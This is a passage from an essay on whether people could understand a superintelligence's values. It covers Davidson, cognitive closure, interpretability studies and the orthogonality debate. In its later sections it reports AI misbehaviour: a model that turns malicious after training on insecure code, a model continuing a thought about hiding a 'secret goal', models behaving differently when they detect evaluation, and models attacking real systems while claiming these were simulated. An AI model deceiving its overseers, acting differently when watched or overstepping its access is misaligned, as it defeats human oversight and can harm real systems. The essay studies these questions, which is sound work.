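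Mantykoski accepts the second option and argues that it is harmless. On his reading of Davidson, cats have no thoughts, because thought requires language, so they differ from people in kind. Martians and people both have language and differ only in intelligence. Many English speakers will never understand the mathematical term "Hausdorff space", but it is still part of English. The Martians could add their own terms to English in the same way, and we could learn them in principle.

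That answers the charge that truth depends on human abilities, but Mantykoski concedes that in practice most Martian concepts might be too difficult for us. People who want to know what a superintelligence is aiming at will get little comfort from hearing that they could in principle learn it if they were more intelligent.

He also considers Martians who communicate in a way that is as far beyond language as language is beyond the signals that pass between us and our pets. He calls this a "superlanguage" and says that it is not a language and does not express truths. This protects Davidson's thesis by narrowing what it covers. The Martians could still be directing their activity at some result, which might involve our planet, and we would not learn what they were going to do by calling that activity something other than thought.

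### Logical aliens and alien concepts

Ludwig Wittgenstein imagined people who sell wood by the area of ground that a pile covers, regardless of its height. If you spread the same logs out, they say there is now more wood and charge more. Philosophers call such beings logical aliens if their reasoning is unintelligible to us. A follower of Davidson would say that we can understand these people, because if we interpret them charitably, we conclude that by "more wood" they mean wood that covers more ground.

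*On being "Other-minded"* (2003) criticises Davidson's followers for ruling out logical aliens before anyone has met any, and for treating communication as mainly a matter of beliefs and objects. Drawing on Wittgenstein, it proposes instead that understanding grows out of acting together in a social setting. On that view, we would find out whether we could understand the wood-sellers by buying wood from them, seeing what they did with the money and perhaps disputing the bill. This removes Davidson's guarantee that we can interpret any mind we recognise, but it does not establish that some minds are closed to us. A superintelligence that ran the trains and answered letters would have many dealings with people, which would give us more evidence of its values than the scientists in *Solaris* had of the ocean's.

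Cappelen and Dever (2024), in *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics*, give two reasons why Davidson's method might fail with a machine. First, we might recognise the machine's activity as intelligent, because it is plainly sorting things into categories, but have no matching categories of our own. Second, the method relies on finding beliefs, desires or rational action, and a machine might produce meaningful outputs without any of these.

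An AI system might use categories that match none of ours. In one thought experiment, people in a community have begun to die younger and nobody knows why. An AI system searches medical records, weather data, crime reports and traffic logs and identifies a crucial factor. It finds the factor in some hospital patients, a flock of migrating birds and a recent area of high pressure, and no word or description in our language covers all three. If the community then removed the factor wherever the system pointed to it, and people began to live longer again, we would have good evidence that the system had found something real, though we could not say what it was.

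This is a problem for the fifth step of Davidson's argument, because success can be evidence of thought even where translation has failed. Mantykoski describes a similar case, in which a colour-blind community has one word, "gred", for both red and green. Its members could still learn that there are two colours by noticing how quickly some visitors find strawberries in a field. Davidson could reply that these failures are local. We know what birds and patients are, and we know that the community wanted to find out why people were dying. The examples therefore show that some of a mind's concepts could be beyond our translation, but not that all of them could be.

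We also can't attribute alien thoughts to something without explaining what makes them thoughts. Cappelen and Dever imagine someone called Alex, who claims that a pet rock is saying that it is snowing. The rock has no beliefs and belongs to no community of speakers, but Alex insists that rocks mean things in their own way, through the position of their quartz crystals. Alex still has to explain why a crystal's position should count as saying anything. Similarly, anyone who says that a machine has values beyond our understanding has to explain what makes them values.

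Cappelen and Dever think people could communicate with such a system without translating it. One way, which they call bridging, is to find ideas of our own that overlap with the machine's or do a similar job, as a description of a painting captures part of what it shows. The other, integration, is to adopt the machine's concept ourselves. We might introduce the word "gloobish" for whatever makes the system's red light flash. But a definition like that lets us refer to the concept without understanding it, just as I could define "iliadic" to mean the same as the opening of the *Iliad* without learning any Greek. If the machine's final value were to make the world more gloobish, we could name that value and use the light to check the machine's progress, but we would not see what it found good about gloobishness.

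### Minds that rewrite themselves

Even on Davidson's own principles, charity might fail for a mind that could alter itself at will. In *Reduction, Elimination and Radical Uninterpretability*, Roden calls an agent "hyperplastic" if it can make arbitrarily fine changes to any part of itself and remain an agent that can keep making them. A person might need hours of therapy to stop the taste of milk from reminding them of something unpleasant, whereas a hyperplastic agent would find the connections in its brain between the taste and the memories and cut them.

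Roden's argument relies on another of Davidson's doctrines, anomalous monism. Davidson held that every mental event is also a physical event, but that no strict laws connect the two kinds of description, because we decide what someone believes by asking what makes the best overall sense of them. Roden concludes that a hyperplastic agent could not work out from a planned change to its brain what it would believe or want afterwards. We normally expect people to keep a belief until they meet evidence against it, but a hyperplastic agent might delete the belief tomorrow for some unrelated reason. Talk of beliefs and desires would therefore be useless for predicting such agents, even to the agents themselves. Charity works by ascribing beliefs and desires, so it would fail too.

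It is doubtful that a lack of strict laws rules out reliable predictions. No strict law connects drinking gin with indiscretion, but people can still predict that one will often lead to the other. Roden answers that such rules hold only for creatures whose design stays fairly constant. But a hyperplastic agent has a reason to keep some things constant. Roden himself supposes that it would have an "Agenda" and would change itself only in ways that served that Agenda. If it wants something done next year, its future self must keep working towards it. Roden thinks the agent would have to write its Agenda in physical terms, not in terms of beliefs and values. Even so, an engineer who could read those terms might be able to state the aim and predict many of the agent's actions.

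### Cognitive closure and universal explainers

The philosopher Colin McGinn gave the best-known version of the idea that some truths are permanently beyond a mind's understanding in 1989. A mind is cognitively closed to a truth if its nature prevents it from forming the concepts that the truth requires. McGinn thought that some natural property of the brain explains consciousness and that human minds are closed to it, as monkeys' minds are closed to things we can grasp. An essay in The New York Review of Books on Nagel's book makes the same comparison with dogs, which cannot understand calculus, and suggests that a more advanced physics might need concepts we cannot grasp.

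The physicist David Deutsch rejects this picture. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) he calls people "universal explainers" and argues that they can in principle understand anything that can be understood. He compares minds to computers. A very simple machine can only do sums, but a machine past a certain threshold can run any program, given enough time and memory. Deutsch thinks that human minds passed a similar threshold when they became able to create explanations. On this view the dog's limits are no guide to ours, because the dog has not passed the threshold. A superintelligence could think faster and hold more in mind, but people could make up for both with machines of their own.

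The disagreement is therefore about whether there could always be a mind able to understand more than the ones below it, or whether minds past some point differ only in speed and memory. It is hard to see what evidence could settle this. McGinn cannot give an example of a truth we are unable to conceive, and Deutsch cannot rely on everything people have come to understand, because a mind with a permanent limit would also have understood many things. Nagel (1998) falls between them. He describes his position on mind and body as close to McGinn's "but without his pessimism", and attributes our failure to understand how the two are related to our present concepts, which might develop.

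More time and memory would make some values easier to interpret. Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that a human mind has a finite number of possible states, so it can never fully understand a mind that has many more. That is right if full understanding means holding a complete copy of the other mind in one's head. But people can write things down, and they seldom need a complete copy of something to understand it. A doctor, for example, can understand a fever without tracking every white blood cell.

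However, outside aids do not automatically bring understanding. A person with a pencil and enough paper could carry out every step of any computer program. If the program takes a trillion steps a second and the person takes one, one second of the machine's work would take the person about 31,700 years. Whoever finished it would have the machine's answer but might have no idea what it was about. Deutsch distinguishes following steps from understanding them. He relies on people's ability to find an explanation, but the dispute is over whether there is always one that a person can take in.

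The two sides also count different beings as "us". Edward notes that Nagel's "us" leaves out anyone whose mental faculties have improved dramatically. A woman with a notebook is still one of us in this sense, but a woman with an implant that let her hold a million things in mind at once might not be. Deutsch could count her understanding as a human success, while Nagel could say she had become one of the superior beings.

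### Whether a superintelligence could teach us

A superintelligence could explain its values to people, so they might not have to work them out by themselves. Good teachers make hard subjects easier, and a superintelligence might be a better teacher than any human. It could choose comparisons to suit each pupil and never lose patience.

Yampolskiy argues that such explanations would often have to leave something out, because an exact account of a decision with billions of contributing factors would be too large for anyone to take in. His example is a mortgage program that weighs a hundred facts about each applicant but gives only the one or two most important as its reasons. Suppose it refuses anyone with more than 15 points against them. An applicant has 5 points for her low income, 5 for a missed payment and 0.2 for each of 98 other things, which makes 29.6. The bank's letter lists only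 the income and the missed payment. She fixes both and reapplies, but she still has 19.6 points and is refused again. The letter was true, but it misled her about what she had to do because it left out the 98 smaller items, which were enough for a refusal on their own.

He supports this with a fact about compression. There are 2^N strings of N ones and zeros but only 2^N − 1 shorter strings, counting the empty one, so no method can shorten them all without losing information. Some decisions may likewise have no exact explanation shorter than the full record. The argument does not show that the decisions people care about are among them, and a good explanation can leave out a great deal without misleading. For example, "The queen sacrifice forces checkmate in twelve moves" omits most of the analysis but still gives the reason for the move.

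Yampolskiy also compares a superintelligence talking to us with a parent whose five-year-old asks where babies come from. The parent may talk about a seed and an egg, which is simplified but true, or about a stork, which is simple but false. The child cannot tell whether the answer is true. A machine that understood people well could make up a similar false story for adults.

Values are harder to check than mathematics. A pupil can test a proof line by line without trusting the teacher, but cannot test a machine's statement that it values human friendship in the same way. The pupil can instead use the statement to predict what the machine will do in new cases, preferably ones the machine did not choose, and check those predictions. Repeated success would be good evidence that the statement was accurate for cases of that kind. It would not rule out an exception in a case nobody had tried,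 or a different value that had led to the same behaviour so far.

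## What present AI systems show about machine concepts and goals

In Cappelen and Dever's thought experiment, an AI system detects a factor that nobody can name. Researchers can look for something similar in real AI systems, because they can record everything that happens inside a program and change parts of it to see the effect. A language model, which learns by predicting text, converts the words it receives into long lists of numbers called activations and computes its reply from them. Pierucci and colleagues propose searching these numbers for "xeno-representations", distinctions that a model uses but humans have no adequate concept for.

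### Locating a representation and saying what it means

Researchers have located a representation when they can identify its pattern of numbers, find it again in new texts, and change the model's behaviour by changing the pattern. They have interpreted it when they can also say what distinction it marks. Researchers often do both. For example, Arditi and colleagues found a pattern connected with refusing requests. The model refused much less when they removed the pattern and more when they added it.

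Pierucci and colleagues think researchers might find a pattern they can't interpret. They imagine one that becomes active for a deceptive promise, a deceptive cadence in music, an exception that changes the reading of a legal rule, and a late branch that changes a computer program's result. We might label it "upset expectation", but that would be too broad if the pattern stayed inactive for a surprise party and a missed train, and we might not find a better label.

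A serious candidate for a machine concept that humans have not named would have to recur across many texts. Changing it would need to have specific effects that random changes of the same size do not have. The labels people tried would also have to fit badly, or keep shifting, while the pattern itself stayed stable. Pierucci and colleagues report no pattern that meets these conditions, and their examples are hypothetical. They attribute this to the search methods, because researchers usually pick a human concept such as truth or refusal, collect examples of it and look for a matching pattern, which cannot turn up anything that nobody has named. The lack of discoveries is therefore weak evidence that such concepts don't exist, but the limits of the methods give no reason to expect any discoveries. Even a pattern that met every condition would show only that the labels tried so far had failed,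 and a later one might fit.

### The counting argument

Pierucci and colleagues also argue mathematically that a model has more possible internal distinctions than people could ever describe. A description is a finite string of symbols, so in principle all possible descriptions fit in one endless list, with the shortest first. Suppose, as an idealisation, that each activation is a number with unlimited decimal places. The model then has infinitely many possible states, and a property is any set of those states, such as all those in which a certain activation is above 0.7.

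The mathematician Georg Cantor proved that no list can include every possible property of the states in an endless series. Given any list of properties, we can define a new one that state 1 has exactly when it lacks the first property on the list, state 2 has exactly when it lacks the second, and so on. The new property differs from every property on the list in at least one state, so the list is incomplete. All possible descriptions can be put in a list, but the properties cannot, so some properties have no description.

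The proof is valid, but it applies equally to a bowl of soup. If we treat the soup's temperature as a number with unlimited decimal places, the soup also has properties that nobody could describe, yet we don't conclude that it has concepts beyond our grasp. The same is true of a human brain. The proof leaves room for xeno-representations in a trained model, but Pierucci and colleagues accept that most of these indescribable properties are arbitrary and that whether a model uses any of them is an empirical question.

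Real computers also store numbers with limited precision, so they have finitely many states. A machine with ten on-off switches has 1,024 states and 2^1024 properties, a number with 309 digits. Anyone could still describe any one of these properties by marking each state 1 if it has the property and 0 if it doesn't. For a real model the problem is length, because such a list would be impossibly long and most properties have no short description.

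Training probably steers models away from those properties. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out that a model handles new cases only to the extent that it has learned regularities in its data, and that regularities make a shorter description possible. A patternless property would be little use for prediction. However, a short description may still be unintelligible. They note that a compressed computer file is shorter than the original but not obviously easier to understand.

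### Whether machines and people end up with the same concepts

Ayonrinde and Jaburi use "alien concept" to mean a machine concept that people could not grasp even with effort and good explanations. They conjecture that AI systems have few or no alien concepts that are vital to their behaviour. In the strong version of the conjecture, people given enough time and suitable aids could understand everything important about how such a system behaves; in the weak version, they could understand most of it. The conjecture resembles Deutsch's claim that people are universal explainers. Ayonrinde and Jaburi acknowledge that they offer no evidence for it, but they argue that explaining neural networks to people can succeed only if at least the weak version holds, which makes the conjecture a working assumption of their field.

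The weak version may not be enough for anyone who wants to know what a machine values, because they could understand almost everything about the machine and still miss the part that matters most.

Some evidence suggests that different AI systems arrive at similar representations. Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, which holds that increasingly capable models tend towards one shared statistical picture of reality, even when they learn from different kinds of data. Gröger, Wen and Brbić corrected the usual measures of similarity for the size of the models and found much weaker evidence of overall agreement. Models still agreed about close neighbours, a pattern they call the Aristotelian representation hypothesis. For example, two models might both place "cello" next to "viola" but differ in how far they place either from "tax return".

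If the world pushes models towards certain concepts, it may have pushed people towards the same ones. But Pierucci and colleagues point out that two models could converge on a distinction that humans lack. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) expect the gap between human and machine concepts to widen. They argue that machines may have seemed to grow more like us as they approached human ability, but that a machine that surpasses it will do things we do not yet know how to do.

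Chess programs provide some evidence both for and against the idea that machines converge on human concepts. AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself and never saw a human game, so it could not have copied its concepts from people. McGrath and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, nevertheless recovered many human chess concepts from its network, which favours convergence. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, examined a different program that plays at grandmaster level. They could detect ideas such as control of the centre with up to 85 per cent accuracy in the early layers of its network, but with only 50 to 65 per cent accuracy in the deeper layers, whose representations they describe as alien. Low accuracy shows only that a human concept is hard to detect at that stage.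 The program might be using a concept we lack, or it might have finished assessing the centre and be comparing moves.

### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

Trying to teach people a machine's concept is a better way to find out whether they can grasp it. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried this with some of the world's best chess players.

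The researchers began with positions in which two versions of AlphaZero, one slightly stronger than the other, preferred different moves. AlphaZero explores many possible continuations before it moves, so they could compare its chosen line of play with worse lines from the same search. They then looked for a set of weights, v, that separated the chosen line from the worse ones. The weights had to satisfy v·z⁺ ≥ v·z⁻ at every step, where z⁺ is the activations in the chosen line and z⁻ is the activations at the same step of a worse line. For plans that work by preventing something, they reversed the inequality. Among the sets of weights that met this condition, they chose the one with the smallest total size, which tends to leave most weights at zero. They treated each resulting set as a candidate concept, without having to specify beforehand what it was about.

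The researchers then applied two filters. For the first, they took an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero that seldom chose the same move as the finished program in positions that illustrated the concept. They trained it on some of these positions and tested it on others, which removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates. The second filter, for novelty, kept a concept only if patterns from AlphaZero's own games could reconstruct it better than patterns from human games could. It removed 27.1 per cent of the remaining candidates, so fewer than 2 per cent of the original candidates passed both filters.

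The pupils were four grandmasters who have all held a world championship title. Each first tried to solve puzzles based on three or four concepts, then studied AlphaZero's solutions to those puzzles, and finally tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody named or explained the concepts to them. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
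|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 |

All four improved, and together they went from solving a quarter of the puzzles to solving nearly half. They did better on eight of the 13 concepts, the same on three and worse on two.

In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a sensible square near the centre. AlphaZero first moved the bishop further forward, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and then brought it back to the grandmaster's square. The pawn's advance weakened the defences around Black's king, so the detour helped White even though it looks like a waste of time. A few moves later, White could give up the queen for a knight and a bishop, a trade that would have left White lost without that weakness. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of four puzzles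 before the lesson and two of four after it. A grandmaster called one of AlphaZero's ideas for the same concept "not natural".

Four people is a very small sample, and Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept. The study had no comparison group that practised on unrelated puzzles, so the grandmasters may simply have learned to look for strange moves, although the researchers think players at this level do that anyway.

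The filters used by Schut and colleagues kept only concepts that a weaker program could learn, and the researchers then tested these on the people most likely to understand them. The study therefore supports the claim that humans can learn some machine concepts that are new to them, but we can't use it to estimate what share they can learn. Nor can we infer that share from the 97.6 per cent of candidates that failed the first filter, because many of them may have been familiar ideas or quirks of a single position.

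The researchers found it hard to say what the puzzles for one concept had in common. The grandmasters seem to have learned to use something that neither they nor the researchers could properly state, as people learn to recognise a composer's style. But they already knew what the manoeuvres were for, because AlphaZero was trained to win, which was their goal too. Learning from a machine with an unfamiliar goal would be different, because people would not already know what its actions were for.

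### New words for machine concepts

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim suggest coining words for machine concepts, because using an existing word encourages us to assume that the machine's concept matches ours. They add a word to a language model's vocabulary and adjust only the numbers that represent it. The new word resembles Cappelen and Dever's "gloobish", except that people can use it in a request and see how the model responds.

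They tried this with a small Google model called Gemma and its own standard for a good answer. Gemma wrote several answers to each request and scored them, and the researchers trained the new word on the contrast between the highest and lowest scorers. When they asked for a tiramisu recipe that was "extremely" good in the new sense, Gemma wrote an effusive one. When they asked for one that was extremely *not* good, it refused, saying it could not provide unsafe recipes. This fits Gemma's scores, which were often lowest for refusals. The effect was small. Over 50 answers of each kind, the "good" answers averaged 3.8 out of 5 and the "not good" answers 3.2.

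In a follow-up, *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) asked Gemma what such words meant. Gemma listed "lack" as a synonym for a word they had trained to produce single-sentence answers. They then asked the unmodified model for "a lack answer" to various questions, and its answers fell from an average of 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The word also worked on Gemini, a larger Google model, where the median fell from 37 sentences to 4. They call "lack" a machine-only synonym because it makes both models answer more briefly, though people don't use it to mean brevity. People can still understand this association once they have heard about it, so it is not an alien concept in Ayonrinde and Jaburi's sense.

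The follow-up also tested how far to trust a model's account of its own concepts, by replacing each new word with Gemma's description of it and checking whether the answers changed in the same way. Across seven simple concepts, the new words closed an average of 92 per cent of the gap between Gemma's normal answers and the training examples, and the descriptions closed 83 per cent. For one word, which made Gemma use "like" very often, the description closed only 32 per cent of the gap, although the word itself worked fully. Gemma's descriptions were usually informative, but identifying the poor ones took a separate test.

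### Human characters and what may lie behind them

A model with familiar concepts could still have strange goals, but *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) argues that this is less likely in present systems than it sounds. The argument is based on how companies train AI assistants. A model first learns to predict enormous amounts of human text, and to do that well it has to represent the people in the text, including what they believe and want. Developers then reward the kinds of answer they like. According to the paper, this second stage mostly selects and refines one character, the Assistant, from the many that the model can already simulate, and that character's traits then largely determine how the assistant behaves.

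This would explain some puzzling results. When researchers trained a model to write insecure code in reply to ordinary requests, it also began to express a desire to harm people. Writing faulty code doesn't lead directly to that desire, but a person who secretly sabotages someone's software is more likely to be malicious in other ways too. When the training requests explicitly asked for insecure code, the malice did not appear, just as a child who plays a bully in a school play doesn't become one. Wang and colleagues found a pattern inside one such model that strongly controlled its bad behaviour. It was also active when the model processed quotations from morally dubious characters in its original training text.

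Marks and colleagues also gave Claude Opus 4 the start of a private thought about hiding its "secret goal of", and the model continued with "making paperclips". They find it extremely implausible that Claude's training rewarded an interest in paperclips. The model more likely drew on the many stories and essays about paperclip maximisers, in which this is a typical goal for an AI. A goal that seems alien may therefore come from human fiction.

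If the persona selection model is right, the motives of a dangerous AI system should look familiar. Marks and colleagues mention ambition, megalomania, paranoia and resentment, which people can understand because they have felt milder versions themselves.

The rival view, known as the "masked shoggoth" after a monster in H. P. Lovecraft's fiction, holds that the underlying model has aims of its own and plays the Assistant for inscrutable reasons. At the other extreme, the model is like an operating system that runs the Assistant and has no aims of its own. Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour its character explains. They also discuss behaviour that no human character would show, such as stating that 9.11 is greater than 9.9, or giving in to a harmful request because it contains a string of gibberish. They attribute this to the model simulating its character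 badly, just as a novelist who is wrong about the boiling point of water will make a chemist character wrong about it too. That may be correct, but the theory becomes hard to refute if it can explain all inhuman behaviour this way.

Evidence from inside the models is also weaker than it looks, because patterns that survive from the first stage of training may be easier to interpret than patterns the second stage creates. If so, researchers would mostly find the human-like ones, as Marks and colleagues acknowledge. Talking to a model can't show whether there is an actor behind the character either, since an actor who never left the role would give the same answers as the character.

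### Fitting values to a model's choices

Another approach is to record what a model chooses, leaving characters aside. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models' stated preferences across a wide range of scenarios fit a utility function, which gives each outcome a number so that the model always prefers the higher one. If a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, no such numbers exist. They found that the preferences were more consistent with one another in more capable models, and concluded that these models have value systems and do not merely parrot opinions.

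Consistency of this kind is very unlikely to arise by chance. Ten outcomes make 45 pairs, and if a model chose at random from each pair, its choices would fit a single ranking only about once in ten million tries.

However, Pierucci and colleagues object that a utility function can summarise a model's consistent choices without identifying the internal process behind them, much as Ann's choice of tea did not show what she wanted. On the persona selection model, the preferences may belong to the Assistant, since a well-drawn character has consistent tastes. A masked shoggoth that played the Assistant well would produce the same results.

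A model may also choose differently when it recognises a test. Pierucci and colleagues cite work by Schoen and colleagues in which models took fewer covert actions when they reasoned explicitly that someone was evaluating them, and more when the researchers removed that reasoning.

Models' stated reasons leave similar gaps. Pierucci and colleagues discuss an investigation that Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, published in September 2026 into security exercises that had gone wrong. The exercises were supposed to be simulations, but a faulty set-up let the models reach real computer systems. One model, Claude Mythos 5, kept writing in its reasoning that everything was simulated, despite mounting evidence that it was not. Making it clearer that the systems were real did not reliably stop the attacks. Anthropic warned against inferring what Claude had believed from what it wrote. Another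 model decided that it had reached a replica of the entire internet, which Anthropic described as reasoning biased towards a conclusion that let the task continue. Pierucci and colleagues do not present the episode as evidence of a xeno-representation, and the bias, at least, is familiar in people who want to finish a job.

### Why later systems may be different

If present models have human-like goals because they learned from human text, then their goals depend on which text they were trained on. In an experiment cited by Marks and colleagues, Tice and colleagues (2026) added descriptions of badly behaved AI systems to a model's early training data, and the resulting assistant behaved worse. Adding descriptions of well-behaved systems made it behave better. Later systems might learn mainly from machine-written text or from rewards for getting results, which would weaken the reasons to expect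 human-like goals.

Training AI systems for results can already move them away from human ways of communicating. Lee, Cho and Kiela took programs that had learned to communicate in human language and rewarded them only for success at a shared task. The programs' messages remained useful to one another but drifted away from ordinary language unless the researchers added constraints to prevent it. Pierucci and colleagues speculate that programs trained together for long enough could also develop shared internal distinctions that help them cooperate but that people do not have. Marks and colleagues are unsure whether their model predicts that the reasoning AI systems write down will stay readable.

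AlphaZero shows that a machine can arrive at many human concepts without human examples, probably because the board and the rules are the same for everyone. But it plays to win because its designers rewarded it for winning, not because anything about chess makes winning worth wanting. If they had rewarded it for losing, it would have needed much the same understanding of chess.

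## Whether greater intelligence would bring values closer to ours

Many people expect a very intelligent machine to become wiser about what to want, as well as better at getting it, and so to end up caring about roughly what we care about.

Whether a machine shares our values is a separate question from whether we can understand its values. Understanding a value here means seeing the point of it. The table gives an imaginary machine for each combination of answers.

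| | Most people share the value | Few people share it |
|---|---|---|
| We see the point | Wants sick children to recover | Wants everyone to obey it, as a tyrant does |
| We do not see the point | Wants coral reefs to survive, for a quality in them that no human can detect | Wants paperclips for their own sake |

The machine that loves reefs would be a welcome but unreliable ally. If reefs lost the quality it cares about and oil slicks gained it, the machine would favor oil slicks instead, and nobody would have predicted the change.

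### Hume and the orthogonality thesis

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that "more or less any level of intelligence" could "in principle" go with "more or less any final goal". He pictures intelligence and final goals as the two axes of a graph, where each point is a possible mind. The axes are orthogonal, or at right angles, because a mind's position on one does not fix its position on the other. He allows for a few exceptions, since a very simple system might not have enough memory for a complicated goal, and a highly intelligent mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

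The orthogonality thesis is about which minds could exist, not which ones people are likely to build. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* warns that people who worry about AI tend to slide from claims about what is possible to claims about what is likely. Bostrom has a separate reason for expecting strange goals. He argued in 2012 that it would be easier to build a machine that counts grains of sand than one with human-like values, though this is less obviously true of programs that learn by imitating human writing.

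The thesis draws support from the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume, who held that beliefs cannot move anyone to act without some desire. "Reason is, and ought only to be, the slave of the passions," he wrote. In *What might superintelligences value?*, an essay for Oxford University Press's blog, the philosopher Tim Mulgan (2015) says that popular debate about superintelligence follows Hume's view. On Mulgan's account, Hume thought that learning about the world should not change our desires. A reader objected that this is too strong, because someone who wants to drink what they believe is a glass of gin will stop wanting it when they learn that it is petrol. But the person still wants a pleasant drink, so Hume's followers can say that knowledge changes what we want as a means but not our final values.

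### The Kantian view that reason constrains ends

Mulgan contrasts Hume with Immanuel Kant, whose followers, he says, think that some things are worth wanting and others are not. On this view, knowledge should change what we want, and the desires of rational beings will eventually converge. The same reader objected that Kant's basic moral principle, which tells people to act only on principles they could want everyone to follow, does not direct anyone towards a particular end. If that is all reason requires, a Kantian machine could go on wanting paperclips but would have to refuse to steal the metal to make them.

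A more recent argument for convergence starts from the definition of superintelligence. Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon argued in 2021 that a mind better than ours in almost every field would also be better at ethics. By this argument, it could surely see that killing everyone to make paperclips was wrong, and would change its goal.

Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, agrees that a paperclip-maximizing machine could think about its goal, but argues that it would still care only about paperclips while deciding whether to change it. If it expected to make a trillion paperclips by keeping its goal and none by taking up nature conservation, it would keep its goal. Häggström can imagine it switching if a more powerful machine threatened to destroy it along with every paperclip in sight, but offered to maintain a mountain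 of 10¹⁷ paperclips if it became a conservationist. It would then give up its final goal because doing so produced more paperclips, not because of any moral insight.

The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why such an intelligent machine could not rise above its narrow outlook. Häggström answered that a machine that did so would never have been a true paperclip maximiser, because its real goal would have been to make paperclips until it found something worthier. This is true by definition, so it doesn't show which of the two kinds of machine people would build.

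Häggström accepts that the argument for convergence would be stronger if some things were good or bad regardless of what anyone wants. It would also have to be true that moral judgements can state such facts and that anyone who accepts such a judgement is moved by it. Bostrom thinks the orthogonality thesis could be true even if all these conditions held. A machine might have a desire strong enough to override its moral beliefs, or it might be superb at planning but lack whatever faculty people use to grasp moral facts. It might also be so alien that it had nothing like beliefs or desires.

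Even if all three conditions held, the machine's values might not move closer to ours. *Against Coercion* (2026) argues that, if moral truth is objective, a machine able to track it would differ from us only where our values are wrong. A machine that discovered moral truths in ancient Rome would presumably have come to disagree with most Romans about slavery. Dan Hendrycks, in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), considers what machines might do if they adopted moral theories that people already hold. A utilitarian machine, which would aim for the most pleasure overall, might decide that humans use too much space and energy and replace them with happier AI systems. A Kantian machine would have to avoid lying to people or killing them, but would not necessarily care whether they flourished.

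### Land's claim that intelligence comes to value itself

The British philosopher Nick Land predicts a different kind of convergence, towards intelligence itself. He thinks the only real purposes are "Omohundro drives", named after the AI researcher Steve Omohundro, which are aims that serve almost any goal, such as gathering resources. In a passage that Malcolm Pollack quotes in *Of Machines and Monkeys*, Land says that nature has only ever produced final values through "hypertrophy of an instrumental value", meaning that a means grows in importance until creatures want it for its own sake. A taste for sugar, for instance, led our ancestors to ripe fruit, and people now enjoy sweets that do them no good.

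Land may be right about where values come from, but that wouldn't make their original purpose the only real one. A woman who took up the piano to please her mother may now play for the music. Pollack adds that if nature sets no higher purpose, he is free to choose any goal, such as loving his neighbour. Land's preference for intelligence would then be one choice among many.

Land's other argument adapts a well-known thought experiment in which Gandhi refuses a pill that would make him want to kill people, because he doesn't want anyone to be killed. Land imagines offering him a pill that would make him vastly more intelligent but might change his values in ways he couldn't foresee without taking it. Land thinks Gandhi should take it, because there is nothing we could sensibly trust more than intelligence to tell us what to do, and anyone who tries to reason their way to refusing is already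 relying on thought.

But Gandhi could instead look for a safer way to become more intelligent, or think for a few years about which of his values he could bear to lose. A person can also rely on thought to make a decision without valuing thought for its own sake, just as a walker can rely on a map without caring about maps.

*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, an essay from April 2026, recasts Land's view as a prediction about competition. It grants that a highly intelligent paperclip maximiser is possible and that intelligence doesn't lead to human morality. But as the machine's understanding of physics improved, it would have to keep working out what counted as a paperclip in the new terms. A rival whose only goal was to become more capable would not have to do this, and might win. According to the essay, this view would be less plausible if machines that could rewrite themselves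 kept protecting arbitrary goals, or if machines with narrow goals regularly beat those that pursued intelligence.

The size of that burden is unknown, and it may be trivial for a mind that can run a solar system. The most intelligent competitor doesn't always win, either. One reader of the essay gave the example of ants, which flourish because they are well suited to their surroundings. A machine with a narrow goal might also need to win only once, if it could then prevent any rival from arising. The essay replies that keeping control forever would itself take enormous intelligence. That gives the machine a reason to stay intelligent, but no reason to abandon its goal of making paperclips.

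### Why curiosity need not be a final value

Curiosity seems the human value most likely to appear in any intelligent mind, because a mind that never investigated anything would learn little. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superintelligence would probably kill everyone, reject this in *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, from the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They think a machine could do everything that curiosity does for us by calculating what new information is worth.

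Suppose a machine wants titanium and can open one of two mines. The first will yield 100 tonnes. The second is equally likely to yield 200 tonnes or nothing, so it also averages 100 tonnes. A survey would let the machine choose the second mine if it is rich and the first if not, which raises the average to 150 tonnes. The machine should therefore do the survey if it uses up less than 50 tonnes of titanium, whether or not the machine is interested in geology.

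Some discoveries are harder to plan for, such as finding treasure by poking at an odd patch of soil. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a machine could notice how often such poking has led to something useful and set aside some time for it. They also doubt that anyone could tempt it with the pleasure of discovery. If an alien offered you a pill that would make you care above all about tiny titanium cubes, you would have no reason to take it, even though the person you became would beg not to change back. A machine that wanted only cubes would likewise have no reason to take a pill that gave it human curiosity.

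They do not claim that every machine will work like this. Training might turn some useful habits into final values, as evolution did with us, which is close to Land's account of where values come from. But they expect the resulting values to be strange. A machine might have 200 odd wants, including a kind of symmetry that means nothing to people, and programs that use memory elegantly, which it wants because that was once useful for something else.

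### How human values came about

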